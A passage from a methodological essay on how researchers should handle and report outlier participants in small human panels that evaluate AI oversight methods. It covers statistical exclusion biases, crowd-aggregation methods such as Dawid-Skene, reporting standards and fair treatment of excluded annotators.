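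André concludes more broadly that an exclusion procedure must be blind to the hypothesis, meaning that it must not use the information whose effect the researchers want to test. Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, replies that blind removal is also unsafe. André had simulated only cases in which the groups had identical distributions. Karch kept most of the same settings: three kinds of data (normal, normal with outliers, and skewed, or log-normal), three outlier rules (based on z-scores, the interquartile range and the median absolute deviation), and cut-offs of 1.5, 2 and 3. But Karch added a real difference of 0.8 between the groups, conventionally a large effect, and in some simulations gave one group four times the variance of the other. Sample sizes ranged from 50 to 10,000, and Karch simulated 100,000 experiments for each combination.

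Without removal, the estimates were unbiased, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference 93 to 96% of the time. With removal across groups, most results were worse, as in these examples.

| Simulated data | Outlier rule | Result after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, real difference, equal variances, sample of 250 | z-score above 2 | Difference 18% too small; intervals contain the truth 56% of the time |
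| Skewed, real difference, equal variances | Median absolute deviation, cut-off 2 | Difference 16% too small at every sample size; intervals contain the truth 86% of the time in the smallest samples and never in the largest |
| Skewed, no difference, unequal variances, sample of 250 | z-score above 3 | False positives 61% of the time |

When one group really does score higher, excluding people far from the overall average brings the group averages closer together, because it tends to remove the best members of the higher-scoring group and the worst members of the other. Suppose that unassisted people average 57% and assisted people 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each group. In large groups with normal scores, a cut-off of two standard deviations from the overall average would reduce the true difference of 18 points to about 16.3.

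Removing outliers within groups assumes that the groups differ, and removing them across groups assumes that they don't, so each method gives wrong results when its assumption is false. Karch therefore recommends removing only values known to be errors, and otherwise using methods that tolerate outliers. One such method is the Yuen–Welch test, which ignores the most extreme values at both ends of each group. It excludes the unluckiest people along with the luckiest, so it avoids the one-sided bias of removing only the top scorer.

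In *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, Villanova (2023) defends removing outliers within each group when a common limit would worsen selection bias, a situation that André's simulations left out. Villanova's tests of this situation supported separate limits. Response times in an oversight experiment could create such a case. People who talk with an assistant take longer over each question, so a single time limit might remove only the slowest assisted people. The researchers would then be comparing the quicker assisted people with all the unassisted people. Separate limits would remove a similar share of each group.

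These positions are compatible because they concern different risks. André's is the most relevant if researchers mainly want to avoid reporting an effect that does not exist, and Karch's if they want to know how large an effect is. Villanova's applies if the conditions themselves change how the suspicious values arise. Karch's simulations started at samples of 50, and André's used the same or similar sizes, so their percentages do not carry over to panels of five, although the reasons behind them do.

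### When the same people serve in both conditions

Everyone in the 2022 experiment served in both conditions, so there were no separate groups in which to look for outliers and no need to choose between one limit and two. André's general principle still applies, and excluding people based on their unassisted scores violates it. A person with a lucky unassisted score tends to have a low uplift, so removing that person raises the average uplift.

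In the earlier example, the model does not help any of the five equally able people. If researchers always drop the top unassisted scorer, a one-sided test at the 5% level that uses the known standard error will falsely show a benefit about 10% of the time. Asking more questions does not lower this rate, because the bias and the standard error shrink by the same proportion.

A rule based on each person's average over both conditions would be safer. If the model has no effect and luck is equally large in both conditions, a high average doesn't indicate whether the person's uplift is high or low. But Karch's objection becomes relevant once the model has an effect. If the model helps weak participants more than strong ones, removing people with high averages overstates the original panel's mean uplift. Villanova's argument matters mainly if researchers remove individual answers, since a common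 time limit would again remove mostly assisted answers.

Researchers can still exclude people outside the target population. A screening test on separate questions does not create false positives, but the result then applies only to people who would pass it.

### When keeping the participant misleads

Keeping a suspicious participant can also bias the results. Suppose the excluded MMLU participant was only as knowledgeable as the other four and reached 84% by searching the web. With the model's help, this person would probably have scored about 75%, like the others. The measured five-person uplift would then be 12.8 points, although the model really raised the accuracy of all five by about 18. On QuALITY, the same assumptions give a measured uplift of 20.1 points instead of 28.2. Keeping the cheating participant would have hidden more than a quarter of the benefit on both tasks.

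Cheating with an AI system is worse for comparisons between models and people, because the human score then partly measures another model. Kwa and colleagues recorded the screens of most of their professionals and discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. However, one set of tasks allowed such tools, and they warn that the human scores there may be too high. Inflated human scores make it harder to see that a model has overtaken unaided people.

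An honest expert distorts the results of a sandwiching experiment by lowering the average uplift and raising the average assisted accuracy. If the model neither helps nor harms the expert, the average uplift on MMLU falls from 18.2 points for the other four participants to 14.6 for all five, which represents neither the four nor the expert, who gained nothing. The average assisted accuracy rises from 75.4% to 77.1% on MMLU and from 76.8% to 79.2% on QuALITY. A study that reported only assisted accuracy would credit the oversight method with knowledge the expert already had.

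An outlier can mislead researchers more when they compare two oversight methods using a separate panel for each. Suppose the methods are equally good, but one panel of five includes someone like the excluded QuALITY participant, whose unassisted score was 40 points above the others'. If only half of that lead remained with assistance, this panel's average score would be four points higher. Researchers who kept everyone to avoid bias could then recommend that panel's method even though it is no better.

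## Panels without an answer key

Bowman and colleagues noticed their two outliers because they knew the right answers. People who supervise AI systems on real work often don't know them, and neither do researchers who collect ratings of essays or images. These researchers commonly screen participants by how often each one agrees with the others. This tends to catch people who answer at random, but it can also remove a participant who is right when the others are wrong.

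### An expert outvoted on four items

Suppose five people answer ten yes-or-no items. All five get items 1 to 6 right. On items 7 to 10, four of them share a misconception and give the wrong answer, while the fifth, an expert, gives the right one.

| Participant | Items 1–6 | Items 7–10 | Accuracy | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Right | Right | 100% | 60% |
| Each of the other four | Right | Wrong | 60% | 100% |

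Without an answer key, researchers can see only how often annotators agree. If they remove everyone who agrees with the majority on fewer than 70% of items, they lose the expert and keep four people who are all wrong on the same four items in ten. They also lose the expert's dissent, which was the only sign that those items were in doubt.

### Why the Dawid-Skene method makes the same mistake

Counting agreements treats all participants as equally reliable. The Dawid-Skene method (1979) instead estimates each person's accuracy and the true answers together. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes how the method alternates between two steps. It uses the current estimates of the answers to estimate everyone's accuracy, then uses those accuracies to improve the estimates of the answers. It usually starts from the majority vote.

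In the simplest version, each person has a single accuracy for all items. Applied to the ten items, with yes and no equally likely beforehand, it works like this:

1. **Start from the votes.** The majority's answer gets a probability of 100% on items 1 to 6, where everyone agrees, and 80% on items 7 to 10, where four out of five agree.
2. **Estimate each person's accuracy.** This is the average probability that their answers are right. Each of the four gets (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.8)/10, or 92%. The expert gets (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.2)/10, or 68%.
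3. **Estimate the answers again.** On items 7 to 10, four people with an accuracy of 92% disagree with one whose accuracy is 68%. The odds in favour of the majority are (0.92/0.08)⁴ × (0.32/0.68), or about 8,200 to 1.
4. **Repeat.** The majority's answers now count as practically certain, so the four rise to almost 100% and the expert falls to 60%. Further rounds change almost nothing.

The method therefore ends up with the same figures as the agreement rule, and is now almost certain of four wrong answers.

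If the researchers started from the expert's answers, the method would reach the correct solution, with accuracies of 100% for the expert and 60% for the others. But under the model, the observed answers are about 590 million times less probable with these accuracies than with the wrong ones, so researchers who compared the two solutions and kept the better fit would still reject the expert.

The error comes from assuming that participants' answers are independent once the true answer is given, an assumption that *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) states explicitly. If four people with 60% accuracy erred independently, all four would be wrong on the same item only 2.6% of the time. In the example, this happens on 40% of items, so the model accounts for their agreement by estimating that they are nearly perfect. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018)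 defends a similar assumption on the grounds that online participants generally don't know, and so don't influence, one another, but people who have never met can still have learned the same misconception.

More flexible versions estimate a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) reports that these versions often overfit small datasets. They also would not help here because they keep the independence assumption.

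### Would the 2022 outlier have looked like the best or the worst?

The ten items are an extreme case because the four non-experts never disagree. In the 2022 study, the outlier's rank when screening by agreement would have depended on how many mistakes the other participants shared. Suppose first that everyone's mistakes on MMLU were unrelated and spread evenly over the three wrong options. The outlier, who scored 84%, would then have agreed with each of the others on about 50% of the questions, while the others would have agreed with one another on about 39%, so the outlier would have ranked first.

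Now suppose the other four all chose the same wrong option on some questions, and the outlier avoided this mistake 84% of the time. With more than about 11 such questions in 100, the outlier would have agreed with the others less than they agreed with one another. So the same person could have looked like the best or the worst member of the panel. Pooling the other four participants' unassisted votes raised accuracy much more on MMLU than on QuALITY, so shared mistakes may have been more common on QuALITY.

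### Screening by agreement in a current study

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, asked 29 people to find defects, such as malformed hands, in 600 AI-generated images. Each person spent about ten hours on the task. The researchers then judged the participants on three criteria:

- **Engagement** was the time a person spent on each image, with more time counting as greater engagement.
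- **Self-consistency** was how well a person's answers agreed when one of 12 selected images appeared a second time.
- **Conformity** was how well a person's answers agreed with those of the majority.

The researchers removed the six participants who failed to meet the thresholds, then classified each image by what most of the remaining 23 had reported.

Each of the six must have failed at least one criterion, but the paper does not specify which, and it gives the thresholds only in its supplementary materials. Some may have clicked through the images carelessly. Others may have noticed defects that most people missed, which would have lowered their conformity, or worked quickly because they spotted defects quickly, which would have lowered their engagement. Better agreement among the remaining 23 would not show that the removals were right, since removing people who disagree raises agreement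 regardless of who was correct.

Removing the six participants could also have changed the results. An image would count as free of defects if 9 to 11 of the remaining 23 participants reported a defect in it. If the six had all reported a defect too, the total would be 15 to 17 of 29, which is a majority. The researchers could repeat the classification with all 29 participants to find out how many images this affects.

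An unusually sharp-eyed person may be unsuitable for a study of how people in general spot defects, but would be the most useful member of a panel that checks a company's images before publication.

Removing six of 29 is also a lot by the standard of *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), which compares several ways to filter out spammers (people who answer without doing the task properly) on relatively subjective questions. Many filters were about equally accurate at identifying spammers, but some were far more likely to remove honest annotators who disagreed with the rest. With most filters, removing more people reduced the variety of opinions without making the filter more accurate, so the filters seemed to work best when they removed very few.

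Standard models can make a minority group look careless when its members are reliable but disagree with the majority. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method that can recover the minority's answers even when the minority has contributed only a quarter as much data as the majority. But the method needs enough people from the minority on each item to distinguish disagreement from spam, and a panel of five with a lone expert doesn't have enough.

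### Known answers and repeated items

The most direct remedy is to include some items whose answers the researchers know. If 20 such items were as hard as the ten in the example, the expert would get all 20 right and the others would each get about 12 right.

Researchers should score participants on the known items separately. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) describes another approach, which replaces the estimated answers with the known ones and handles the remaining items as usual. In the example, suppose the researchers know the answers to items 7 and 8 and start from the majority vote on the rest. The method then estimates an accuracy of 80% for the expert and for each of the other four. Four people at 80% still outvote one, with odds of 64 to 1, so the method gets items 9 and 10 wrong.

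Known items also have to be hard enough. Researchers usually know the answers to items that are easy to check, and if all the known items resemble items 1 to 6, every annotator gets full marks. When a task is beyond every available expert, there may be no suitable hard items.

Repeating items, as Hu and colleagues did, needs no answer key, but it measures consistency rather than accuracy. Someone who guesses at random on 12 repeated yes-or-no items has only about a 2% chance of giving the same answer both times on at least ten of them. Someone who always answers "yes" will be consistent on all 12, and so will four people who firmly hold the same misconception. *Balancing Quality and Variation* finds that spammers are often less random than honest annotators, so a consistency check may miss many spammers and flag honest people who are unsure.

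### Hyper questions

Baba notes in *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing* that methods like Dawid-Skene often fail when most people are wrong, because they treat people who agree with the majority as reliable. Baba and colleagues developed a method for finding a few experts among many people who guess. It combines several items into a "hyper question", and two people agree on it only if they gave the same answer to every item.

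Two people who guess at random agree on one yes-or-no item half the time, but they agree on all five items in a set only about 3% of the time. Two experts who are each right 90% of the time agree on all five about 37% of the time. The experts' combination of answers can therefore win the vote on a hyper question even when guessers greatly outnumber them. The researchers repeat this for many sets of items, convert each winning combination back into votes on its items, and take a final majority vote on each item.

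*Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi, 2019) tested the method on six sets of specialist questions, each answered by between 36 and 111 online workers. Hyper questions beat ordinary majority voting on all six. Accuracy rose from 65% to 100% on questions about Pokémon and from 67% to 85% on medicine, but only from 55% to 61% on science. The best single worker did better than hyper questions on five of the six sets and matched them at 100% on Pokémon.

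Kawase and colleagues proposed a related method that repeatedly removes the worker who agrees least with the others until only the two most reliable remain. For each question, it accepts the answer these two agree on. If they disagree, it adds workers back until two agree. The method was more accurate than the best single worker on English, medicine and science questions.

Both methods would fail on the ten items. The four people with the misconception give identical answers to any set of items, so they would win every hyper question, and the second method would remove the expert first. Kawase and colleagues prove that a group chosen by a version of their method is very unlikely to include a non-expert, but only if there are at least two experts, the non-experts guess at random, and there are enough items. For a panel of five with two experts who are right 90% of the time on yes-or-no items,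 the proof requires about 300,000 items for 95% certainty. Far fewer may suffice in practice, but adding items would not help if the panel has only one expert and the others share a misconception.

### Surprisingly popular answers

A lone expert often knows that the others are likely to be wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this knowledge by asking people for their answer and for the share of the others they expect to agree with it. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

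Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and expected to be in the minority. "No" was therefore more popular than predicted, which makes it the chosen answer.

The method can select the expert's answer in the panel of five. Suppose that on item 7, the four people with the misconception each predict that 95% of the panel will give their answer, and the expert predicts 80%. The average prediction is 92%, but the actual share is 80%, so the method selects the expert's answer. If the four had predicted 75%, the average would have been 76%, and the method would have selected the wrong answer. The method therefore depends on people with the misconception overestimating how many others share it.

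The "surprisingly popular" method of Prelec and colleagues made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 items, including state capitals, skin lesions and art prices. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* reports mixed results on real forecasts. The method did worse than an ordinary vote among 32 people who considered themselves extremely knowledgeable, but it did best among people with high scores on a knowledge test. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) used predictions about other people's forecasts in a different way, and their method outperformed all the others they tested on 500 two-option problems.

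In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, the method was almost infallible with large samples and good but imperfect with small ones. With a panel of five, it can fail often even on easy items. Suppose people get an item right 95% of the time but predict that only 90% will. In a large panel, the right answer is more popular than predicted, so the method selects it. In a panel of five, one wrong response reduces the right answer's share to 80%, below the prediction, so the method selects the wrong answer. This would happen on about 23% of such items, whereas a majority vote would be wrong on about 0.1%.

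### Confidence, reasons and discussion

Weighting votes by confidence is simpler, but it helps only if the people who are right are more confident. On the Philadelphia question, both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly.

To test confidence weighting, Carro and colleagues took people who had judged the same debate separately and sorted them afterwards into 72 artificial groups of three. With votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With ordinary majority voting, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. The gain was about 19 points with both kinds of vote, so it came from the debate. Weighting added about three points, or two more correct groups out of 72.

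Human judges' confidence partly predicted their accuracy in these experiments. After a debate, they were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100.

Researchers can also ask participants for their reasons. Someone who says that Philadelphia is not the capital can name Harrisburg, and anyone can look that up. When a reason is harder to check, the researchers still have to decide whose argument is better without knowing the answer.

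Letting the panel settle the matter by discussion may not help either. Carro and colleagues had 127 people read a debate and then discuss their verdicts in small groups for three to ten minutes. Before the discussion 80 of them were right, and afterwards 79 were, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Discussion can also make a lone expert give in. Carro and colleagues studied this with panels of AI judges to which they had assigned correct or false beliefs. When all the judges were copies of one model, those in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one (25.8% versus 17.7% with three judges, and 16.5% versus 8.6% with seven). When the panels mixed different models and personas, minority judges were less likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one (18.7% versus 25.8% with three judges, and 11.1% versus 27.8% with seven), although the evidence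 for this reversal is strong only in the seven-judge panels.

These results are for language models, and people may behave differently. But panelists with similar training may share misconceptions, much as copies of one model do. Researchers who want panelists to discuss their answers should therefore record each person's answer, confidence and reasons beforehand. Otherwise, the data won't distinguish an expert who gives in from someone who agreed all along.

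## Analysing and reporting an exclusion

Some outliers fit no exclusion rule because nobody anticipated them. By the time researchers notice such an annotator, they usually know something about the results and have hopes for them. *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors* (Bakker and Wicherts, 2014) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 38% admitted having decided whether to exclude data after looking at the effect on the results. A late decision can't be as trustworthy as a rule set in advance, but researchers can limit their own influence on it and show readers how much the results depend on it.

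### Deciding after the scores are in

1. Freeze the data. Save a read-only copy of every answer, log and time stamp, including the outlier's, before anyone edits anything. If the outlier still has sessions to complete, let them finish, because a missing score causes more trouble than an awkward one.
2. Ask someone who has not seen the assisted results to decide. Give this person the description of the target population, the unassisted answers and any evidence about the cause of the high score, such as a supervised retest. Leave out names.
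3. Record the decision with its date, its reason, who made it and what they had seen. If the study has a preregistration, add the decision there as a dated amendment.
4. Run the main analysis with the outlier and without.
5. If the outlier's assisted score is missing, calculate the highest and lowest results that it could have produced.

Blinding gives only partial protection. Anyone who sees an unassisted score of 84% can work out that removing it will probably raise the uplift, even if they don't know whether the study's conclusion depends on it. The selection effect also remains, since the unassisted score is part of the uplift whoever decides on the exclusion. It helps to ask for a general rule, such as "exclude anyone above 70%", and to apply it to every group in the study. The rule may then also remove someone the researchers would have liked to keep.

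If both analyses support the same conclusion, it matters little which one comes first in the paper. If they don't, the conclusion depends on the exclusion, and the researchers should state this in the abstract.

The invented panel from the discussion of outlier tests can illustrate the last two steps. Suppose that its members answer 100 questions in each condition, with these results:

| Participant | Unassisted | Assisted | Uplift |
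|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 73% | 21 points |
| B | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| C | 58% | 76% | 18 points |
| D | 64% | 77% | 13 points |
| E | 84% | 86% | 2 points |

Excluding E makes the uplift look both larger and more precise. The mean rises from 13.8 points with all five annotators to 16.8 without E, and the 95% confidence interval narrows from 4.8 to 22.8 points to 11.2 to 22.3 points.

Suppose that E had left before the assisted session. The same calculation as for the 2022 study gives an uplift for all five of 1.6 points if E had done no better than guessing (25%) and 16.6 points if E had got everything right. Researchers could narrow this range by assuming that E would have done at least as well as B, the weakest of the others with help, which raises the lower bound to 10.6 points. But a persuasive assistant can mislead strong participants too, so researchers should also report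 the wider range. In a panel of 30, the same missing score would leave a range of only 2.5 points. These bounds account only for the missing score, not for the additional uncertainty from having so few people.

### A separate case, a median or a statistical model

If E is an honest expert and the study is about non-experts, the clearest solution is to leave E out of the average and describe E separately. The researchers can give both scores and explain how E questioned the assistant and when E overruled it. Readers then learn what happened but not how common such people are. They also learn little about whether assistance helps experts, because the 95% confidence interval for E's uplift runs from about −8 to 12 points.

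A median suits a study of typical workers, where E belongs in the panel but shouldn't dominate the result. The median uplift of the five is 15 points, and it would still be 15 if E had lost 20 points with the model's help, but the mean would fall to 9.4. A median can therefore hide serious harm to the strongest participant. Researchers also have to specify how they calculated the median uplift, since the difference between the median assisted score (76%) and the median unassisted score (58%) is 18 points, not 15.

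With five people, the median is also very uncertain. The simplest confidence interval runs from the lowest uplift to the highest, here from 2 to 21 points. It misses the population median only if all five people fall on the same side of that median, which has a probability of 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.25%. Even this widest possible interval therefore has a confidence level of only 93.75%.

A statistical model with person-level effects keeps everyone in the analysis and gives each person their own baseline and uplift. It assumes that individual uplifts are scattered around a common mean and estimates that scatter. It then pulls each person's estimate towards the mean, more strongly when the scatter seems small or the person's data are noisy. This works well with 30 people, but five people give a poor estimate of the scatter. For example, the uplifts in the invented panel have a standard deviation of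 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 21.

With 100 questions per condition, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about six points, so the model would attribute much of E's difference from the others to luck. A simple version would estimate E's uplift at 7 to 9 points, depending on how it estimates the scatter, although E actually gained only 2. If E gained little because E already knew most of the answers, this correction makes the estimate worse.

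Whichever method researchers choose for a panel of five, they can also print every annotator's scores, as in the table above. Ten numbers take up less room than a description of the model and let readers try the other methods themselves.

### What reporting standards require

Medical researchers widely use the CONSORT checklist to report randomised trials. Its flow diagram shows how many people the researchers assessed, enrolled, assigned to each group and analysed, and how many they lost at each stage and why. The CONSORT-AI extension adds 14 items for trials of AI in medicine.

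Researchers in other fields can give the same information in a few lines. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) does so for an online experiment that 861 people started. Of these, 117 didn't complete the study, 152 failed a tutorial and 92 ran out of time. The researchers removed another 70 for obvious misbehaviour, leaving 430.

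The American Psychological Association asks researchers, in its reporting standards, to describe their criteria for excluding participants and how they treated outliers. Its publication manual, as Bakker and Wicherts quote it, prohibits "omitting troublesome observations from reports to present a more convincing story". In 2011, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn proposed a more specific rule that researchers who remove observations should also report the results with those observations included. This may be the most useful rule for a small panel, and researchers can follow it in one sentence.

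*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is closer to oversight research. It covers experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare the two groups. Several of its 33 guidelines concern exclusions. Under these, researchers should preregister their criteria, report every exclusion with counts and reasons, and repeat the analysis without the exclusions. Blinded reviewers should handle protocol violations, and researchers should keep a timestamped log of data-quality decisions and state who had authority over the analysis.

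The instruction "Post-hoc exclusions must be pre-registered" probably means that researchers should fix in advance the rules they will apply once the data are in. Taken literally, it would forbid unforeseen exclusions, but another guideline permits departures from the plan if researchers document and justify them as they happen. Nobody has yet studied whether following the guidelines improves research.

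McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* for AI developers who publish benchmark tests of their models' chemical and biological capabilities. If a developer compares the model with people, the standard's checklist asks for three things:

- a description of the human sample and how the researchers recruited it
- statistics on human performance, and any differences between the human test and the AI test
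- an account of how the researchers got people to perform at their best

A good answer to the first item would include any annotators who were excluded. McCaslin and colleagues treat human uplift studies as a separate method and offer preliminary guidance for them in an appendix.

None of the rules described here covers removing people for doing too well. The 2026 guidelines list "performance-based thresholds" among possible criteria without specifying whether they apply to high or low scores, but their rationale is that inattentive or unqualified participants add noise. The warning signs they recommend monitoring, such as very fast completion, identical responses and duplicate internet addresses, also point to carelessness or fraud. A researcher could follow all these rules without considering that removing a top unassisted scorer tends to increase the uplift. A report of an exclusion for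 high performance should therefore also state the direction in which the exclusion probably moved the result.

None of the standards covers the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues either. It was neither a medical trial nor a test of chemical or biological knowledge for a model report, and it had no randomly chosen group without AI.

### How researchers report exclusions in practice

Older psychology articles show how easily exclusions can go unmentioned. Bakker and Wicherts examined 2,667 statistical results in 153 articles that six journals published between 2001 and 2010. Researchers reported removing outliers in 92 of the articles and reported no removals in the other 61. Bakker and Wicherts expected the articles with reported removals to have weaker evidence, smaller samples and more errors, but found no significant differences.

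Bakker and Wicherts found that in 41% of the articles without reported removals, the sample size did not match the degrees of freedom of the t tests. An ordinary t test comparing two groups has two fewer degrees of freedom than it has participants. If an article describes 60 participants and a test with 55 degrees of freedom, the researchers must have analysed only 57 people. The other three may have left a question blank, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone removed an outlier. But if some of these articles left out exclusions, the articles with and without reported removals were more alike than they seemed, which could explain why Bakker and Wicherts found no differences between them.

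Readers can make this check only if researchers report the sample size, and for human baselines in AI research they often don't. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 papers that introduced tests in which AI models answer questions about images. Fifty-two of the papers had no human evaluation, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only 21, about a fifth, reported how many people were behind the score. Kang and colleagues point out that poor documentation doesn't mean the human studies were poor. They did not record whether the papers mentioned exclusions, which would have been impossible to assess in most cases.

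McCaslin and colleagues describe a related problem in developers' reports on new models, which may claim that a model scores above the human average without defining how expert the people were. Outside readers could not tell if a developer had excluded the best performers.

Some researchers have recently reported more about their exclusions. Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered study, *Unpacking Interpretability*, of which solutions to packing problems people find easiest to understand. They report that 87 people completed the task and 73 remained after exclusions, and they give the count for each exclusion rule in a supplement.

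### Two studies that checked their own exclusions

Senoner and colleagues tested whether their exclusions mattered. They asked 56 workers at a Siemens factory to inspect 200 images of circuit boards for defects. Some workers saw only an AI system's quality score for each board, while others also saw a heatmap of possible defects. Under preregistered rules, the researchers removed workers who ran out of time, approved every board, or had accuracy more than three standard deviations below their group's average.

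A table in the supplement gives the exclusions by group. Six of the eight excluded workers had seen only the score, and five of those six were excluded because they ran out of time. This imbalance could have distorted the comparison, so the researchers repeated it under different combinations of the exclusion rules. With all 56 workers, the heatmap raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 7.7 in the main analysis of 48. In a second experiment, 118 radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-ray images. The gain was 4.4 points with everyone included and 4.7 with five people excluded.

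The exclusions lowered one estimate slightly and raised the other. Both became more precise, with standard errors falling from 2.8 to 2.2 points in the factory and from 2.1 to 1.8 among the radiologists. In each experiment, one result lost statistical significance under one combination of rules, but the estimated gain was about as large as under the others. The main weakness is that the accuracy rule excluded only people with unusually low accuracy, so a worker three standard deviations above the average would have stayed in.

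An exclusion rule can also depend on help that only one group receives. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which tested whether people do worse on their own after working with an AI assistant. In their first experiment, participants worked on 12 fraction problems with or without the assistant and then three more without it. The researchers removed people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems.

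These rules removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only six of the 191 who had the AI assistant, which could supply the answers. They probably kept many people who were weak at fractions in the AI group while removing similar people from the other group. The AI group then solved 57% of the final problems and the other group 74%. Liu, Christian and colleagues acknowledged that the exclusions might have inflated this gap.

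In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test that everyone took before getting any help. They removed 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the other group, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The new exclusion rule may explain part of the change, but the researchers also altered the interface and gave participants practice.

The third experiment used reading comprehension. After exclusions, 85 people remained in the AI group and 83 in the other. As an additional check, the researchers made the groups equal in size by dropping the two people in the AI group with the lowest scores on the final questions. This worked against their hypothesis because it raised the AI group's average from 76% to 78%, closer to the other group's 89%. The difference remained statistically significant.

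Researchers who claim an uplift can run a similar check by dropping the participant who gained most. In the invented panel, that participant is A, and the other four have a mean uplift of 12 points. This figure is deliberately pessimistic and should not replace the main estimate, but it shows that the benefit doesn't depend on one person. In the 2022 study, the exclusions favoured the researchers' hypothesis, so the corresponding check would have been to repeat the analysis with the two excluded people included.

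### Treating the excluded person fairly

Researchers should not treat excluding someone from an analysis as a finding of misconduct. A participant who did the work should receive full pay, including any bonus for accuracy, unless there is good evidence that they broke the rules.

Rejecting a worker's submission on a recruitment platform harms them more than leaving their answers out of an average, because other researchers use approval records to decide whom to admit. Senoner and colleagues, for example, accepted only workers with an approval rating above 95% for their online experiment, so a single rejection would have excluded any worker with 20 or fewer submissions.

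If researchers suspect cheating, they should let the participant explain or take a supervised retest before they report anything to the labelling company. A high score alone is weak grounds for a complaint that could get someone fired. If the doubt remains, the researchers can exclude the data, pay the person and make no accusation.

A panel of five also offers little anonymity. Bowman and colleagues thanked ten participants by name but left open whether two of the people they had hired had cheated. They didn't identify the two, so readers could suspect any of the ten. Researchers can avoid this by telling participants what the paper will say before asking whether they want to be named. They can also report the doubt without accusing anyone by describing it as a limitation that applies to every participant, for example by writing that they had no means of detecting outside help.

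Privacy does not have to prevent researchers from publishing individual scores. The instructions for the 2022 experiment warned participants that their conversations, ratings and choices might eventually become public, so publishing the excluded participants' assisted scores would have revealed less than they had been warned to expect.

### A checklist, applied to the 2022 study

The checklist below combines the most useful requirements of existing standards with points that matter particularly when excluding a high scorer. The right-hand column applies it to the paper by Bowman and colleagues, including its three appendices, which contain instructions and sample conversations but add nothing about the exclusions.

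| What to report | The 2022 paper |
|---|---|
| How many people the researchers hired, excluded and analysed in each group | Yes. Five hired, one excluded and four analysed for each task. |
| The target population, the exclusion rule and when the researchers set them | Partly. It describes the non-experts that sandwiching needs but gives no cutoff or date. |
| The reason for the exclusion | Yes. Both people probably lacked too little knowledge or skill for sandwiching. |
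| The excluded person's score in every condition | Partly. It gives the unassisted scores only. |
| The main result with and without the person, or bounds | No. |
| Who decided, when, and what they knew about the results | No. |
| The evidence about the cause, and any remaining doubt | Partly. It mentions talent and possible cheating but doesn't describe the evidence. |
| How the exclusion may have changed the conclusions | Partly. It names a selection effect and the lost chance to see assistance fail, but not the effect on the size of the uplift. |
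| Whether the excluded person's notes and transcripts contributed to other findings | Unclear. The results cover four people per task, but the acknowledgements thank all ten for their notes. |
| Pay and treatment | Partly. It gives the minimum pay for all participants but nothing specific to the two. |

This is better than leaving readers to infer from the degrees of freedom that a participant is missing. The most important omission is the pair of assisted scores. Without them, readers can only calculate a range for the uplift of everyone hired. Stating who made the decision and when would have shown whether the researchers already knew the assisted results.

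### A model disclosure

The following paragraph shows how researchers could report excluding participant E from the invented panel. Its figures, dates and events are also invented.

> We hired five people and excluded one, participant E, from the main analysis. E answered 84 of 100 questions correctly without assistance, while the others averaged 57.3%. We had not set a limit on unassisted scores beforehand. On 3 March, before anyone had calculated the assisted scores, a colleague from another project decided to exclude E because our study concerns people who cannot answer most of these questions alone. By then, E had also answered 25 of 30 new questions correctly on a supervised video call, so outside help is unlikely to explain the first score. With the model's help, E scored 86%. The mean uplift was 16.8 points without E (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 22.3) and 13.8 points with E (4.8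 to 22.8). Excluding E therefore made the benefit look larger and more certain, although we find a benefit either way. Our main result does not apply to people as knowledgeable as E, and one such person is too few to show whether the model helps them. We paid E in full, and E agreed to the publication of these scores. The appendix lists each participant's scores.
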